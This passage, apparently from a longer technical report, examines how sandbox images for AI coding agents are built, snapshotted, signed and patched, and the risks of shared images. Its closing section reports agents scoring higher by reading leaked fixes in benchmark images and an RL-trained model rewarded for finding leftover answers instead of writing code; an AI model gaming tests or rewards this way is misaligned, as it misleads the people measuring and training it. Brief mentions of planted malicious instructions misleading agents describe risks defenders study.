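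DigitalOcean keeps the container as it is and builds a full virtual machine around it. The disk has Ubuntu 24.04, Docker, a service that keeps the codex-universal container running, and a firewall that admits only SSH connections. This is easier than converting the image, but the operator must separately update Ubuntu and Docker outside the container and OpenAI's tools inside it. The image is also large, and DigitalOcean recommends a server with 8 GB of memory and 80 GB of storage.

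### Starting from a snapshot

On a fresh start, the virtual machine boots its kernel, starts the first process, and loads the agent and the services it needs. On DigitalOcean's server, the first start takes several minutes because the container must set up its language runtimes.

A full snapshot avoids repeating this work. The operator starts one virtual machine, waits until everything is ready and pauses it. The monitor then saves the machine's memory and the state of its processors and devices, and the operator keeps a matching copy of the disk. To start another machine, the monitor restores this state and lets the processors continue from where they stopped. Programs resume with their files open and their data loaded. The monitor can make the start even faster by leaving most of the memory in the snapshot file and loading each part when the guest first uses it.

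The machine also resumes with anything else that was in memory, such as a login token or an outdated clock, which is hazardous when many machines start from one snapshot. An image built from a recipe contains no running programs or saved memory, so it avoids this problem.

Many services save only the disk. This keeps installed packages, but programs have to be restarted. Companies call this a snapshot too, and DigitalOcean uses the word for the stored disk of its ready-made server. Docker uses it even more loosely, comparing building any image to taking a snapshot.

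OpenAI does something similar for Codex. It copies a project's default branch into a container, runs the setup script and saves the container's state for up to 12 hours. For a later task, it resumes this state, switches to the branch the task needs and runs an optional maintenance script. The maintenance script matters because the setup script may have installed packages for an older version of the project. OpenAI discards the saved state automatically if the user changes either script, the environment variables or the secrets, but the user has to reset it if a change in the project makes it incompatible.

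Any saved state delays updates. If a developer rebuilds an image at noon to fix a flaw in Git, sandboxes that start from a snapshot taken that morning still have the flaw. The developer has to replace the snapshot as well as the image.

### Component lists, provenance and signatures

A matching digest shows that an image hasn't changed since the digest was calculated, but not what the image contains or who made it. Publishers can attach records that help answer these questions. Each record should include the image's digest so that nobody can pass the record off as describing a different image.

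A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists an image's components and their versions. For the seven-line recipe, it would include Ubuntu's packages, Node.js, `example-agent` and the packages the agent needs. When somebody announces a flaw in a component, an operator can search the SBOMs of all their images for it. An SBOM proves only that a person or scanning tool reported these components. Scanners often read package managers' records, so they can miss a program that a downloaded script installed, like the agent in Fedora Magazine's recipe. OCI's format also has an optional field for the base image's digest, which helps an operator find images built on an outdated base.

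Build provenance records which service built an image, the source code and recipe it used, and the digest of the result. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for protecting software on its way to users, defines three build levels. Level 1 requires provenance. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to separate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing the signing key.

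If the build service is trustworthy, good provenance makes it hard to secretly replace an image between the source code and the download. It doesn't show that anyone reviewed the source code, and it may omit some of what the build downloaded, because SLSA doesn't require a complete list. Other people can check the result only if the recipe produces identical bytes each time, which is a practical reason to fix the dates.

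To sign an image, the publisher uses a private key to compute a signature over the image's digest, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed this exact content. However, that person could have stolen the key, and an old image's signature stays valid even after flaws are found in the image. The signature has no effect unless something checks it. In Kubernetes, for example, an administrator can set the cluster to reject images that lack a valid signature from an approved publisher.

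An image can have all three records and still be harmful. Suppose somebody hides password-stealing code in version 1.4.3 of `example-agent`, and the publisher unknowingly includes that version in a new image. The image passes every check because the SBOM correctly lists version 1.4.3, the provenance correctly names the recipe and the build service, and the publisher's signature is genuine. Once somebody discovers the theft, operators can search their SBOMs for version 1.4.3 and replace every image that contains it.

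## Who maintains the environment, vendor or developer

To retire a bad version of `example-agent`, somebody has to build a clean image, and everybody who runs the old one has to switch. Who does this depends on the product. Some vendors publish an example for developers to run, a recipe to copy, or a base to extend, while others run the whole environment themselves.

### An example to run

Anthropic's computer-use container is a complete demonstration that includes the harness. When it came out in October 2024, Willison ran the ready-made image on his computer with one Docker command. A web page showed a chat panel next to an Ubuntu desktop, where he could watch Claude use Firefox.

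Anthropic says the example is "meant to help you get started" and explains what developers need to build their own. Screenshots and files stay in the developer's environment, except for what the harness sends to the model. The developer decides what the container may reach. Anthropic suggests minimal privileges, no login details, an allowlist of domains and a person to confirm important actions, but the developer has to put these precautions in place.

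A third company can also be involved. For example, Modal shows how to run Anthropic's prebuilt image in a Modal sandbox. Modal then maintains the machine, Anthropic maintains the image, and the developer has to notice when either changes.

### A recipe to copy

Anthropic publishes a dev container for Claude Code as three files: a configuration file for the container and editor, a Dockerfile, and a firewall script that blocks all outgoing traffic except to the domains that Claude Code and the development tools need. Developers copy the files into their projects and adapt them. Anthropic's *Development containers* calls the container "a working example rather than a maintained base image".

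The firewall runs inside the container, so the container needs extra capabilities to change network settings. Claude runs under an account without administrator rights and normally can't use those capabilities. Like any firewall inside a sandbox, this one fails if hostile code gains administrator rights there. Anthropic lets developers leave out the script and the capabilities if they have their own network controls.

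Anthropic also warns that if the user turns off permission prompts, the container doesn't stop a malicious project from sending out anything the container can access, including Claude Code's own login credentials. It therefore recommends dev containers only for trusted repositories. A default-deny firewall makes unattended work on a company's own code safer, but it doesn't give enough protection to run a stranger's project.

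Developers who already have a dev container can add Claude Code through a Feature, which takes one line of configuration instead of the three files. They then have to set up any firewall separately.

### A base to extend

Cloudflare publishes sandbox images with version numbers, such as 0.12.14. The default image has Ubuntu 22.04, the JavaScript runtimes Node.js 22 and Bun, and common utilities. Other variants add Python 3.11 or the coding agent OpenCode. A developer writes a recipe that starts from one of these images and adds what the project needs. According to Cloudflare, its deployment tool builds the result and uploads it to Cloudflare's registry.

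Docker's templates for coding agents work similarly. Docker's *Codex* describes a template that starts OpenAI's agent with one command, and users can add their own tools. Codex runs in it without approval prompts, so the user relies on the microVM around it. The sandbox reads only the Codex settings in the project folder, not the user's personal settings on the host. Users whose personal settings make Codex more cautious lose that protection unless they repeat the settings in the project.

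Docker now runs sandboxes for customers as well. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) reports that the hosted version also uses microVMs, and that users can move work to it from their own machines with the same commands.

### A service the vendor runs

OpenAI and Anthropic both run their coding agents as cloud services. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* explains that each Claude Code session gets a new virtual machine with Ubuntu 24.04, about 16 GB of memory and 30 GB of disk. The image includes common languages, Docker and two databases. Users can't open a shell on the machine, but they can write a setup script that runs with administrator rights before Claude starts. They can't replace the image, but they can run their own as a container inside the virtual machine.

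Mistral's *Sandbox environment* describes much the same arrangement for the company's coding agent, in which each session gets its own sandbox and Mistral deletes the sandbox afterwards. Anthropic's Managed Agents also give each session a fresh container, according to Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*.

Customers can also take over part of such a service. Anthropic lets organisations run Claude Code's cloud sessions on their own infrastructure, with mostly the same experience for developers. Anthropic says the organisation is then responsible for isolation, egress control and Git credentials. An administrator therefore can't tell from the name "cloud session" who has to patch the machine.

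### A Codex cloud task from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks Codex to fix a failing test in a Python project. The project uses a package from her company's private registry, which requires a token, and she has stored the token as a secret in the environment's settings. OpenAI describes the following sequence:

1. OpenAI creates a container from the `universal` image and checks out the repository at the branch or commit she selected.
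2. Her setup script runs with internet access. It uses the token to download the private package. For projects that use one of six common package managers, such as npm or pip, Codex can install dependencies without a script.
3. OpenAI removes the secrets and applies her internet settings. By default, the agent has no internet access.
4. The agent runs commands in a loop, edits the code and runs the tests. If the repository has a file called `AGENTS.md`, the agent uses it to find the project's test commands.
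5. Codex shows its answer and a list of the changes. The developer can ask for more work or open a pull request, which proposes the changes to the project.

For up to 12 hours, later tasks can resume the prepared container and run only the optional maintenance script. OpenAI says that only setup scripts can use secrets, so a maintenance script that has to download a newer private package may fail.

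The order of the steps keeps the token away from the agent, and the agent can't easily send the source code anywhere. But the developer's script can expose the token. Variables that the script sets with `export` don't carry over to the agent, because the script runs in a separate shell session, so OpenAI suggests adding them to a start-up file, `~/.bashrc`, or to the environment's settings. This is fine for ordinary settings, but if the developer writes the token to that file, the agent can read it later. OpenAI doesn't claim to search the disk for copies of a secret.

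The setup phase is also risky because installing a package can run code written by strangers while the container has both the token and internet access. A malicious package could steal the token before the agent starts. The developer can reduce this risk with a lock file and a token that can only download packages.

By default, Claude Code's cloud sessions can reach a long list of domains while Claude works, including package registries, GitHub and all of `*.amazonaws.com`. Anyone can rent storage from Amazon, so this list allows far more than package downloads. Users can choose a shorter list or no access, but the same setting applies to the setup script, which can then install packages only from registries on the list. The sessions also have no dedicated store for secrets. Claude's commands and anyone who uses the environment can read its environment variables throughout the session, so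 Anthropic advises against putting keys in them. Codex's separate phases are the better fit for a project that needs private packages during setup but no network access afterwards.

### Who is responsible for what

The table shows who maintains each part under the products' normal arrangements. "Unstated" means the vendor's guide to the environment doesn't assign the task, although a contract or another document might.

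| Task | Computer-use container | Claude Code dev container | Cloudflare images | Docker's Codex template | Codex cloud | Claude Code cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch host kernel | Developer | Developer, or a cloud host | Unstated | Developer | Unstated | Unstated |
| Patch guest kernel | No separate one on Linux | No separate one on Linux | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
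| Patch system packages | Anthropic updates the image; developer downloads it | Developer | Cloudflare for the base; developer for additions | Docker for the template; developer for additions | OpenAI for the image; developer for additions | Anthropic for the image; developer for additions |
| Patch language runtimes | Same as system packages | Developer | Same as system packages | Same as system packages | OpenAI; developer can choose versions | Anthropic; developer can install others |
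| Update agent program | Anthropic updates the code; developer downloads it | Updates itself by default if installed as a Feature | Cloudflare for OpenCode; developer for others | Unstated | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Set egress rules | Developer | Developer, from Anthropic's example | Unstated | Developer, from Docker's defaults | Developer, behind OpenAI's proxy | Developer, behind Anthropic's proxy |
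| Hold credentials | Developer | Developer | Unstated | Developer, on the host | OpenAI, for setup only | Anthropic's proxy for GitHub; no secrets store |

Most of the unstated cells concern kernels. On a hosted service, only the vendor can patch the host, so responsibility is fairly clear, but the guides don't specify how soon the vendor will act. That timing matters after a flaw like the one that exposed microVM hosts in October 2026.

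Both hosted coding services leave egress rules largely to the customer. The vendor provides a proxy and default rules, but it can't know whether a project needs to reach a payment service or only a package registry. A customer who expects the vendor to handle security may never look at these rules.

Managing credentials is also partly the customer's job. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* says that a cloud session can access any repository the connected GitHub account can see. Installing Anthropic's GitHub app on only a few repositories doesn't change this. A company that wants to limit sessions to certain projects has to restrict that account's access on GitHub.

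### How one fix reaches each sandbox

Suppose Ubuntu releases a fix for a serious flaw in Git. With the computer-use container, Anthropic has to rebuild its image, and the developer has to download the new one and replace the running container. A developer who doesn't want to wait can build the image from Anthropic's Dockerfile instead.

In the dev container, the developer has to install the fix by rebuilding the image from scratch. Claude Code normally updates itself, so a developer who sees the newest version of the agent might wrongly assume that the rest of the container is current too.

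A version tag on Anthropic's Feature, such as `:1.0`, fixes only the version of the installation script, which always installs the newest Claude Code. A developer who wants a particular version has to install it from the Dockerfile and turn off automatic updates.

Cloudflare has to publish a new version of its image, and the developer has to change the version number in the recipe and deploy again. The developer could also add a line to the recipe that upgrades Git on top of the old base.

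A hosted service should be easiest to patch, since the vendor can replace the image for everyone. But saved environments can delay the fix, by up to 12 hours on Codex. Anthropic saves the disk after the setup script runs and reuses this snapshot for about seven days, rebuilding it sooner if the user changes the script or the allowed domains. If Anthropic doesn't also replace snapshots after an urgent fix, an environment could keep the old version of Git for most of a week. Its guide doesn't cover this case, but a user can force a rebuild by editing the script.

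A team that rebuilds its own image every night could therefore have the fix before some users of a hosted service, while a team that copied a recipe two years ago and hasn't updated it since wouldn't have the fix.

### What the maintenance records show

The vendors' labels give some idea of how much support to expect. Anthropic describes its dev container as an example, and Docker labels its Codex template "Early Access". Anthropic called Claude Code's cloud service a research preview in September 2026, but its *Get started with Claude Code in the cloud* lists the eligible plans without that label, so the preview may have ended. None of the guides to these environments includes a vendor commitment to fix known flaws within a set time.

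A demonstration and a supported product can contain the same software, but somebody has promised to keep the product working and secure after its first release. An image that anyone can download may look like a product even if its publisher has made no such promise.

Anthropic has updated its computer-use example for newer models. In 2025, Anthropic's *Computer use* told developers to download the latest version to get new tools for the Claude 4 models and Claude Sonnet 3.7. *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* later announced a separate demonstration. By October 2026, Anthropic's documentation recommended starting with the company's programming libraries or a partner's integration, but still linked to the original example. These updates don't show how often Anthropic rebuilds the image with security fixes for Ubuntu and Firefox, which are very important when an agent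 browses the web.

Old copies of the example's harness can also stop working. On Anthropic's API and Google Cloud, Claude 5.5 and later models reject earlier versions of the computer-use tool. Anthropic's migration guide lists nine changes, including removing a header and running several actions in order. A developer who wants a new model therefore has to update the harness, but will get no error message for keeping a browser with known flaws.

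OpenAI's codex-universal has only a partial public record. OpenAI created the repository on 11 May 2025, and a snapshot from 11 June shows 38 open issues, 84 forks and a last upload on 28 May. The project was then only a month old, and OpenAI has since added several languages, so these figures are weak evidence of its condition today. Open issues also include questions and feature requests, so their number doesn't measure security flaws.

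Cloudflare's version numbers make it easy to see which release a project uses. By convention, a number that starts with 0 means the software may still change in incompatible ways. Most of the images are based on Ubuntu 22.04, which receives standard security fixes until 2027. Cloudflare's example of a custom image is less current. Its three pinned Python libraries date from mid-2023, so readers who copy the example unchanged start with libraries that are more than three years old.

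Hosted images can contain old software too. Anthropic lists Node.js 21 and Ruby 3.1 among the tools in its cloud sessions, but the Node.js project stopped supporting version 21 in June 2024, and the Ruby project stopped supporting 3.1 in March 2025. Anthropic may have good reasons to include them, since customers have old projects that need them. But even if Anthropic updates the image often, it can't install fixes that the Node.js and Ruby projects no longer make.

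Copies of the same script can fall out of sync even within one company. One user reported that version 1.0.5 of Anthropic's Feature came with an older firewall script than the main Claude Code repository. The newer script had a fix for name lookups in certain Docker networks, and without it the user's firewall failed to start. A single report doesn't show how many people this affected, but Anthropic evidently has to update each copy separately.

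Developers make further copies. One developer published *init-firewall.sh*, a script for Claude Code containers adapted from Anthropic's. Its opening comments name the exact version of the original, so it is possible to check later what Anthropic has changed, but someone still has to do the comparison. Many people who paste a script into a project don't record the version.

### The case for vendor maintenance

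A vendor can fix a problem once for all its customers. Its staff know the agent better than most customers do, and they can test one configuration thoroughly. If a thousand companies each build their own image, each may have to discover separately that a package manager fails behind a proxy. Anthropic has found that Bun has this problem in its cloud sessions and tells all its users about it.

The GitHub proxy in Claude Code's cloud sessions is an example of what this expertise can provide. It keeps the real token out of the virtual machine. It also refuses to push changes to any branch except the one the session is working on, so a manipulated agent can't overwrite the project's main branch through Git. A company could build such a proxy itself, but a five-person team writing a shopping app probably won't.

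Isolation is an even stronger reason to leave the work to a vendor. Running microVMs for untrusted code requires people who track kernel vulnerabilities and can restart hosts at short notice. A cloud company has staff who do this full time, but at a small firm the person responsible for the server may be on holiday when a patch comes out.

The main objection is that customers have to take most of this on trust. They can't inspect the host, and because there is no published deadline for patches, they can't judge whether the vendor patched it quickly enough. Vendors usually have an incentive to maintain the environment well, since a serious breach would be expensive, but their priorities may still differ from a customer's. Anthropic supports several old runtimes because it has many customers, while a bank that uses only Java would prefer an image without them.

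A hosted image can also change without notice. Anthropic, for instance, installs the latest stable version of Go and says that the memory and disk limits may change. A test that used to pass could therefore start failing even though nobody has touched the project. In Codex, developers can pin the versions of the main language runtimes, but this doesn't pin every system package.

Developers can at least detect some changes. On Claude Code's cloud service, a session doesn't start if the setup script reports an error, so a developer can have the script check the version of an important compiler and stop if it has changed. Anthropic skips the script when it reuses a snapshot, but the snapshot also keeps the old compiler. This check is crude and stops work until somebody responds, so it makes sense only for programs whose version matters.

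### The case for developer maintenance

A developer who builds the image can decide what goes into it. A team that writes only Python doesn't need Ruby, PHP or two databases. A smaller image downloads faster, and a scanner reports fewer flaws to assess.

Removing unused programs improves security less in a temporary sandbox than on a public web server. An attacker usually can't reach a Ruby program that nobody runs, and hostile code that can start it is already inside the sandbox. Programs that run with administrator rights are the most valuable to remove.

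Local policy is a better reason for developers to maintain the environment themselves. Anthropic's cloud service doesn't let administrators apply one allowlist to every member's environments, and it doesn't support logins that need a browser, such as Amazon's single sign-on. A hospital that must keep patient records on its own network may have to run the sandbox itself. It can then enforce network rules on its own firewall and connect the agent to internal services without opening them to the vendor.

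Putting a policy in a container image doesn't enforce it. Anthropic suggests copying an organisation's Claude Code settings into the dev container from the Dockerfile, but notes that anyone who can edit the repository can remove that step. Developers can also run Claude Code outside the container. Anthropic calls the shared container a convention and recommends device management software for companies that need to prevent this.

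Another advantage is that a developer can read the Dockerfile and firewall script line by line and keep the exact image for an investigation. But few people will read everything the build downloads, and a review becomes outdated when the next build installs new versions. Inspection helps most if the team pins the image and reviews the changes in each update.

Maintaining the image also makes a team less dependent on one vendor, because the team can move a standard container to another cloud company if prices rise or a service closes. The model provider still controls part of the system, however, as the nine changes to computer use show. A team that uses Claude may still have to rewrite its harness when Anthropic changes the tool, even if the team owns every file in its sandbox.

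The most serious objection to developer maintenance is that developers may neglect it. A copied recipe keeps working as its base image ages, so nothing reminds the team to update it, and Anthropic can't update a file in a customer's repository. Anthropic also suggests keeping Claude Code's login and settings on a separate storage volume, so that users don't have to sign in after every rebuild. A malicious instruction in those settings would remain even if the team rebuilt the image regularly.

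### Dividing the work

Most teams can split the maintenance between vendor and developer. A vendor is usually better placed to maintain the hypervisor and the host kernel, because the work is difficult and much the same for every customer. The developer knows which packages the project needs, which addresses it has to contact and how much its credentials should allow. Cloudflare's arrangement and self-hosted sessions divide the work at different points.

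For a small team without anyone to run servers, a hosted service is probably the safer choice, as long as the team shortens the list of allowed domains and limits the GitHub account's permissions. The unstated patching times are a real weakness, but the realistic alternative is a container that nobody updates. A large company that already rebuilds and scans its images every week can reasonably add an image for agents, since the existing process covers most of the work.

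The official examples are useful to both vendors and developers, as long as nobody relies on them for maintenance. A team that copies one should record the version, name someone responsible for the copy, and rebuild it on a schedule. If nobody can take that responsibility, the team shouldn't maintain its own image.

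## What is gained and risked when many users share one base environment

A team that gives up its own image usually moves to one that many others use. The publisher can then fix a fault for all users at once, though a fault in the shared image can also reach all of them. How far a fault spreads and how easily anyone can remove it depend on what the users share.

### A recipe, a stored image or a running state

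Teams that share only a recipe each build their own image from its instructions. The images differ because each build installs the package versions available that day. If somebody hides malicious code in a package and the maintainers remove it a week later, only the teams that built during that week have it. A mistake in the instructions ends up in every image, and each team has to correct its own copy of the recipe.

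Users of one stored image start from the same bytes. If the publisher built the image during the week when the malicious code was available, every user gets that code, including those who first download the image a year later. The publisher can replace the image in one step, but users who pinned the old digest keep the old content.

When users share a snapshot, every copy starts with the same memory as well as the same files. This can cause harm even if the image has no mistakes, because programs rely on certain values being unique.

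AWS's *Working with snapshots* explains that when a developer builds an "image" for the Lambda MicroVMs service, AWS captures a Firecracker snapshot that includes the memory of running processes. Because of the name, a developer may think of this as an ordinary image and not expect every copy to contain a password loaded during the build.

### The same average with a different worst case

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent deployments and needs 30 days to patch a serious flaw. Each deployment has a 1% chance of being compromised during that time. These numbers and the results below are illustrative.

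If every deployment has its own image and the deployments fail independently, the company should expect 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 compromises. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1, so most results would be between 7 and 13, and the chance of 30 or more is less than one in a million.

If all 1,000 of the company's deployments use one image, and a flaw in it affects either all of them or none, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 are compromised and a 99% chance that none are. The expected number of compromises is still 10, but the standard deviation is now 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 99.5.

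A shared image may also get fixes sooner. If its publisher patches it in 2 days instead of 30, and the risk is proportional to the exposure time, the chance of compromise falls from 1% to about 0.067% (1% × 2/30).

| Arrangement (illustrative) | Expected compromises | Standard deviation | Chance of at least one | Chance of losing all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent images, patched in 30 days | 10 | 3.1 | Over 99.99% | Practically zero |
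| One shared image, patched in 30 days | 10 | 99.5 | 1% | 1% |
| One shared image, patched in 2 days | 0.67 | 25.8 | 0.067% | 0.067% |

The fast-patched shared image is clearly the best choice for someone who runs a single deployment, because it cuts her own risk by a factor of 15. Other people's failures matter to her mainly if she needs help when everyone else does.

The company has more reason to worry about the worst case. Its staff might repair ten deployments in an afternoon, but a thousand simultaneous failures could stop the business. Suppose the cost of an incident grows with the square of the number of deployments lost. That square averages about 110 for the independent images and about 667 for the fast-patched shared image. Under this assumption, sharing is better only if the publisher patches within about eight hours.

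The example also assumes that attackers are equally interested in both arrangements, but a shared image is a more valuable target because one successful attack works on every copy. The fast-patched shared image still has the lower average unless its risk per day of exposure is at least 15 times that of a separate image.

On the other side, separate images are rarely independent, because they tend to contain the same libraries. If *n* is the number of deployments, *p* the chance of compromise and *ρ* the correlation between any two deployments, the standard deviation is:

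√(*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*])

With *ρ* = 0.1, this is already 31.6, ten times the figure for independent images. A company could therefore pay to maintain a thousand different images and still lose many of them to one flaw.

### Known flaws in popular images

The argument for sharing depends heavily on those 2 days. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz, 2026) provides the largest recent evidence on how well publishers maintain popular images. The researchers collected data on 12.7 million repositories on Docker Hub, Docker's public registry, and ranked images by their own downloads plus those of the images built on them. They then scanned the top 52,895, which account for 84.7% of all recorded downloads. Scanners reported at least one known flaw in 96.3% of these images and at least one critical flaw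 in 93.4%.

The study also found a flaw in zlib, a compression library, that was directly present in 23,013 of the scanned images. Another 1,129,391 images inherited the flaw by building on them. The number that inherited it is probably higher, because the study mapped only 44% of the repositories. Shared libraries also make supposedly separate images fail together, and nearly 45% of the scanned images had this flaw.

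An image's download count had practically no correlation with its number of distinct known flaws (−0.01). That total could hide faster fixes for urgent flaws if popular images kept many minor ones, but the correlation was also negligible for critical flaws (−0.04, using the ranking that includes downstream downloads). The flaws were counted on one day, so these figures don't measure how quickly publishers react. Still, a user can't assume that an image is well maintained just because many people depend on it.

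Recent updates were a better sign of fewer vulnerabilities. Images updated within the past year had a median of 414 reported vulnerabilities, compared with 1,085 for the rest. These totals add up the results of three scanners, so a flaw that all three report counts three times. The three agreed on only 2.7% of the distinct flaws, and even the best one missed about a third. A team that compares a vendor's image with its own should therefore use the same scanners on both, preferably more than one.

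Some reported flaws do not matter in an agent's sandbox. Known flaws in the download program curl, found in 53.9% of the images, are more concerning than most because an agent may use curl to contact an untrusted server.

Older studies suggest that fixes can take far longer than 30 days. *Threat Modeling and Security Analysis of Containers* (2021) cites a study of more than 2 million Docker Hub images and reports that software makers took 181 days on average to fix a flaw, and image developers took another 422 days to include the fix. By the proportional rule in the example, 422 days would bring a risk of about 14%. These averages can include many images that nobody maintains any more, so they are weak evidence about a vendor with full-time staff.

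People who build on a shared image add their own delay. *Docker under Siege* (2025) reports that about half of such images used a base that was already outdated when developers built them, typically by less than a month. Compared with the latest base available, about 70% were outdated, with a median lag of more than five months. *Closing the Gap* (2026) appears to restate this result as 70% of images being more than five months behind, which is a stronger claim than the median supports. Even if a publisher patches its image in 2 days, users remain exposed until they rebuild theirs.

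A shared image such as codex-universal also tends to be large because it has to suit many projects. *An Effective Docker Image Slimming Approach* (2025) notes that many official images include vulnerable packages that some users don't need. But removing unused languages would probably leave most of the serious flaws in place. In the scan by Kapelinski and colleagues, operating-system packages accounted for 76.9% of the serious findings and language packages for 21.7%. The components with the most widespread flaws were zlib and the encryption library OpenSSL, which many small images need too.

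### Malicious code in old images

In early 2024, a contributor using the name Jia Tan hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools used on many Linux systems. Jia Tan had spent two years earning the trust of its developers. Several Linux distributions, including Debian and Fedora, shipped the malicious packages before the backdoor became public at the end of March.

More than 16 months later, the security company Binarly found 12 Debian images with the backdoor still available on Docker Hub. It discovered them while checking nearly 15 TB of images for malicious code (*Persistent Risk*, 2025). It then searched for images built on those 12 and brought the total to more than 35. Docker offers no index of which images extend a given base, so Binarly searched a list of repositories it had compiled by hand. It also looked only one generation down and only at Debian, so there were probably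 more.

These images pose little danger to most agents. To use the backdoor, an attacker needs its private key, a running SSH server in the container and a network route to that server, and agent sandboxes seldom accept incoming connections. But the images would presumably have stayed online just as long if the malicious code had been better suited to attacking sandboxes.

According to TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images*, Debian declined to remove the backdoored images because they were outdated. Binarly agrees that people should use current images but thinks leaving the old ones online is too risky. Binarly sells software that detects backdoors, so it benefits from the alarm, but it published the digests for others to check. Its list also weakens Debian's argument, because four of the images built on Debian's were the latest version their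 publishers offered, so their users couldn't have avoided the backdoor by updating.

The case also shows that newer software can be less safe. All the Debian images that still had tags were development versions dated 11 March 2024. Users who rebuilt from Debian's newest packages that day got the backdoor, which they would have avoided by pinning a clean image from before the attack.

Sometimes the publisher of an image is the attacker. *An Effective Docker Image Slimming Approach* mentions 17 images on Docker Hub that secretly mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers. People downloaded them more than 5 million times in one year, and the attackers earned about $90,000. A signature wouldn't have protected these users, because the attackers could have signed the images themselves.

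### Caches and leftover files

Codex saves containers for up to 12 hours. For Business and Enterprise customers, OpenAI shares them among everyone with access to the environment, so once one developer has waited for the setup script, her colleagues start from the result.

Suppose the setup script runs at 9:00 and installs a malicious package that the registry removes at 10:00. Tasks that start at 15:00 may still contain the package, even if the developers who start them have never heard of it. One person can reset the cache for the whole team, but someone has to know that it's necessary. After a reset, the next task has to wait for the setup script to run again, whoever starts it.

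Codex saves the environment's state after the setup script runs and before the agent starts work, so a developer's later edits shouldn't appear in a colleague's new task. Anything the script wrote to disk can appear there, however. This makes a token left in a start-up file more serious, because agents working for several people can read it. A company should limit who can change the setup script as carefully as it limits who can change a shared build server.

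If an operator reuses a whole sandbox, files from the agent's work can also remain. One user's agent might leave behind private documents that the next user can read, or an altered program that the next agent runs. Podala Narasimha recommends a separate temporary sandbox for each session to prevent contamination in one session from affecting another.

A new sandbox doesn't protect against malicious instructions in files that the operator deliberately keeps. Anthropic mentions memory files and the working folders of scheduled and long-running agents. If several agents share such a folder, one malicious instruction in it can mislead all of them.

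### Copies that resume with the same secrets

Copies of a snapshot are alike down to the values in the processor's registers. Brooker (2022), an AWS engineer, explains that this much similarity can cause problems.

Random numbers are the clearest example. Programs often calculate them as a long sequence from a secret starting value. If a web server chooses that value when it starts, and the operator then takes a snapshot and restores 100 copies, all 100 will calculate the same sequence. They may give different customers the same supposedly unique identifier, or create encryption keys that someone with access to another copy could predict.

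Duplicate values also cause ordinary faults. *#snapsafety* (2024), a set of AWS slides from FOSDEM, mentions copies that share a network address and several clients that change database entries under the same identifier.

*Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) describes two further problems. A snapshot writes memory to storage, including secrets the programmer never meant to save. Open network connections also break, because the protocols are designed for one client at the other end. Each copy then has to reconnect, which uses up some of the time the snapshot saved.

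Identical memory layouts are another weakness. Operating systems normally load programs at random memory addresses so attackers can't predict where anything is. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) warns that copies of one snapshot may have the same layout, so an attacker who learns the layout of one copy could use it against the others. The paper suggests making a new snapshot periodically or rearranging the memory as each copy loads. Making a new snapshot is simpler, but all copies made from it will still share a layout.

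Software can repair some of this if it can detect that it is running in a copy. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies a virtual device that gives the guest a random 128-bit number and changes it whenever somebody copies or restores the machine. A program that detects the change can reseed its random number generator and replace its identifiers.

However, the kernel can't do this for every program. *#snapsafe* (Chalios, 2022) reported that Linux had begun to reseed its own random-number generator after a copy, but that other generators and existing identifiers stayed the same. A program that asks the kernel for each random number is therefore safer than one that calculates its own sequence.

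AWS puts much of the responsibility on developers, warning that anything unique their code generates during the build will be the same in every machine started from that image. It tells them to create identifiers and secrets after a machine starts, using a command that runs then, and to check that their encryption library gets its randomness from the kernel. Developers can easily test for duplicates by starting two machines from the same image and comparing the identifiers and keys they generate. For a real password, it is safest to load it only after the snapshot, because restarting a random-number generator won't remove the password from memory.

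### Benchmark images that contained the answers

A shared image can also have faults that are not security flaws. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, are the best-measured example. SWE-bench gives an agent a bug report from a real software project and the project's code from before the fix, then runs the tests from the original fix. According to Epoch AI, each task needs its own environment with the project in exactly its pre-fix state, and Docker images specify these environments. By sharing the images, researchers avoid rebuilding hundreds of old projects and can be more confident that their agents started from the same files.

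The images also contained each project's version history, which in many cases included the later fix. An agent could find the answer while looking through the history, as a human programmer might when investigating a bug. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that this problem appeared in SWE-bench and again in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark designed to replace it.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi et al., 2026) compared scores in the public SWE-Bench Pro images with scores in copies that had the same working files but no later history. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 57.45% to 50.58% in the copies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.66 percentage points and GPT-5.4 lost 3.32, while other models hardly changed.

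Every user had the same faulty images, but the fault helped some models much more than others, so it could change rankings as well as scores. In the public images, Opus 4.6 scored about one point higher than GPT-5.2, but without the later history it scored about six points below GPT-5.2's public score. The instructions also affected how much a model gained. One Qwen model that was told to inspect the history scored 21 points higher than it did in the cleaned images.

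A shared build recipe can cause the same mistake. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that the code used to build images for a multilingual version of SWE-bench removed later history from Python projects but not from projects in other languages. It cleaned the 300 tasks and retested eight models, and none scored higher than before. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 percentage points and Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0. Each model was run only once before the cleaning and once after, so small changes may be chance, but an 8-point drop is harder to attribute to chance.

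Training in faulty images can affect the model itself. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes training an agent by rewarding it for completed tasks. In one early run, the model used leftover copies of the answer, such as those in package caches, in 12.33% of its attempts at one group of coding tasks. These attempts made up 42.84% of the rewarded attempts, so training partly rewarded the model for finding answers instead of writing code. The developers removed the leftovers they had identified. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that its developers removed later history from their training images too, and tested each solution in a separate environment.

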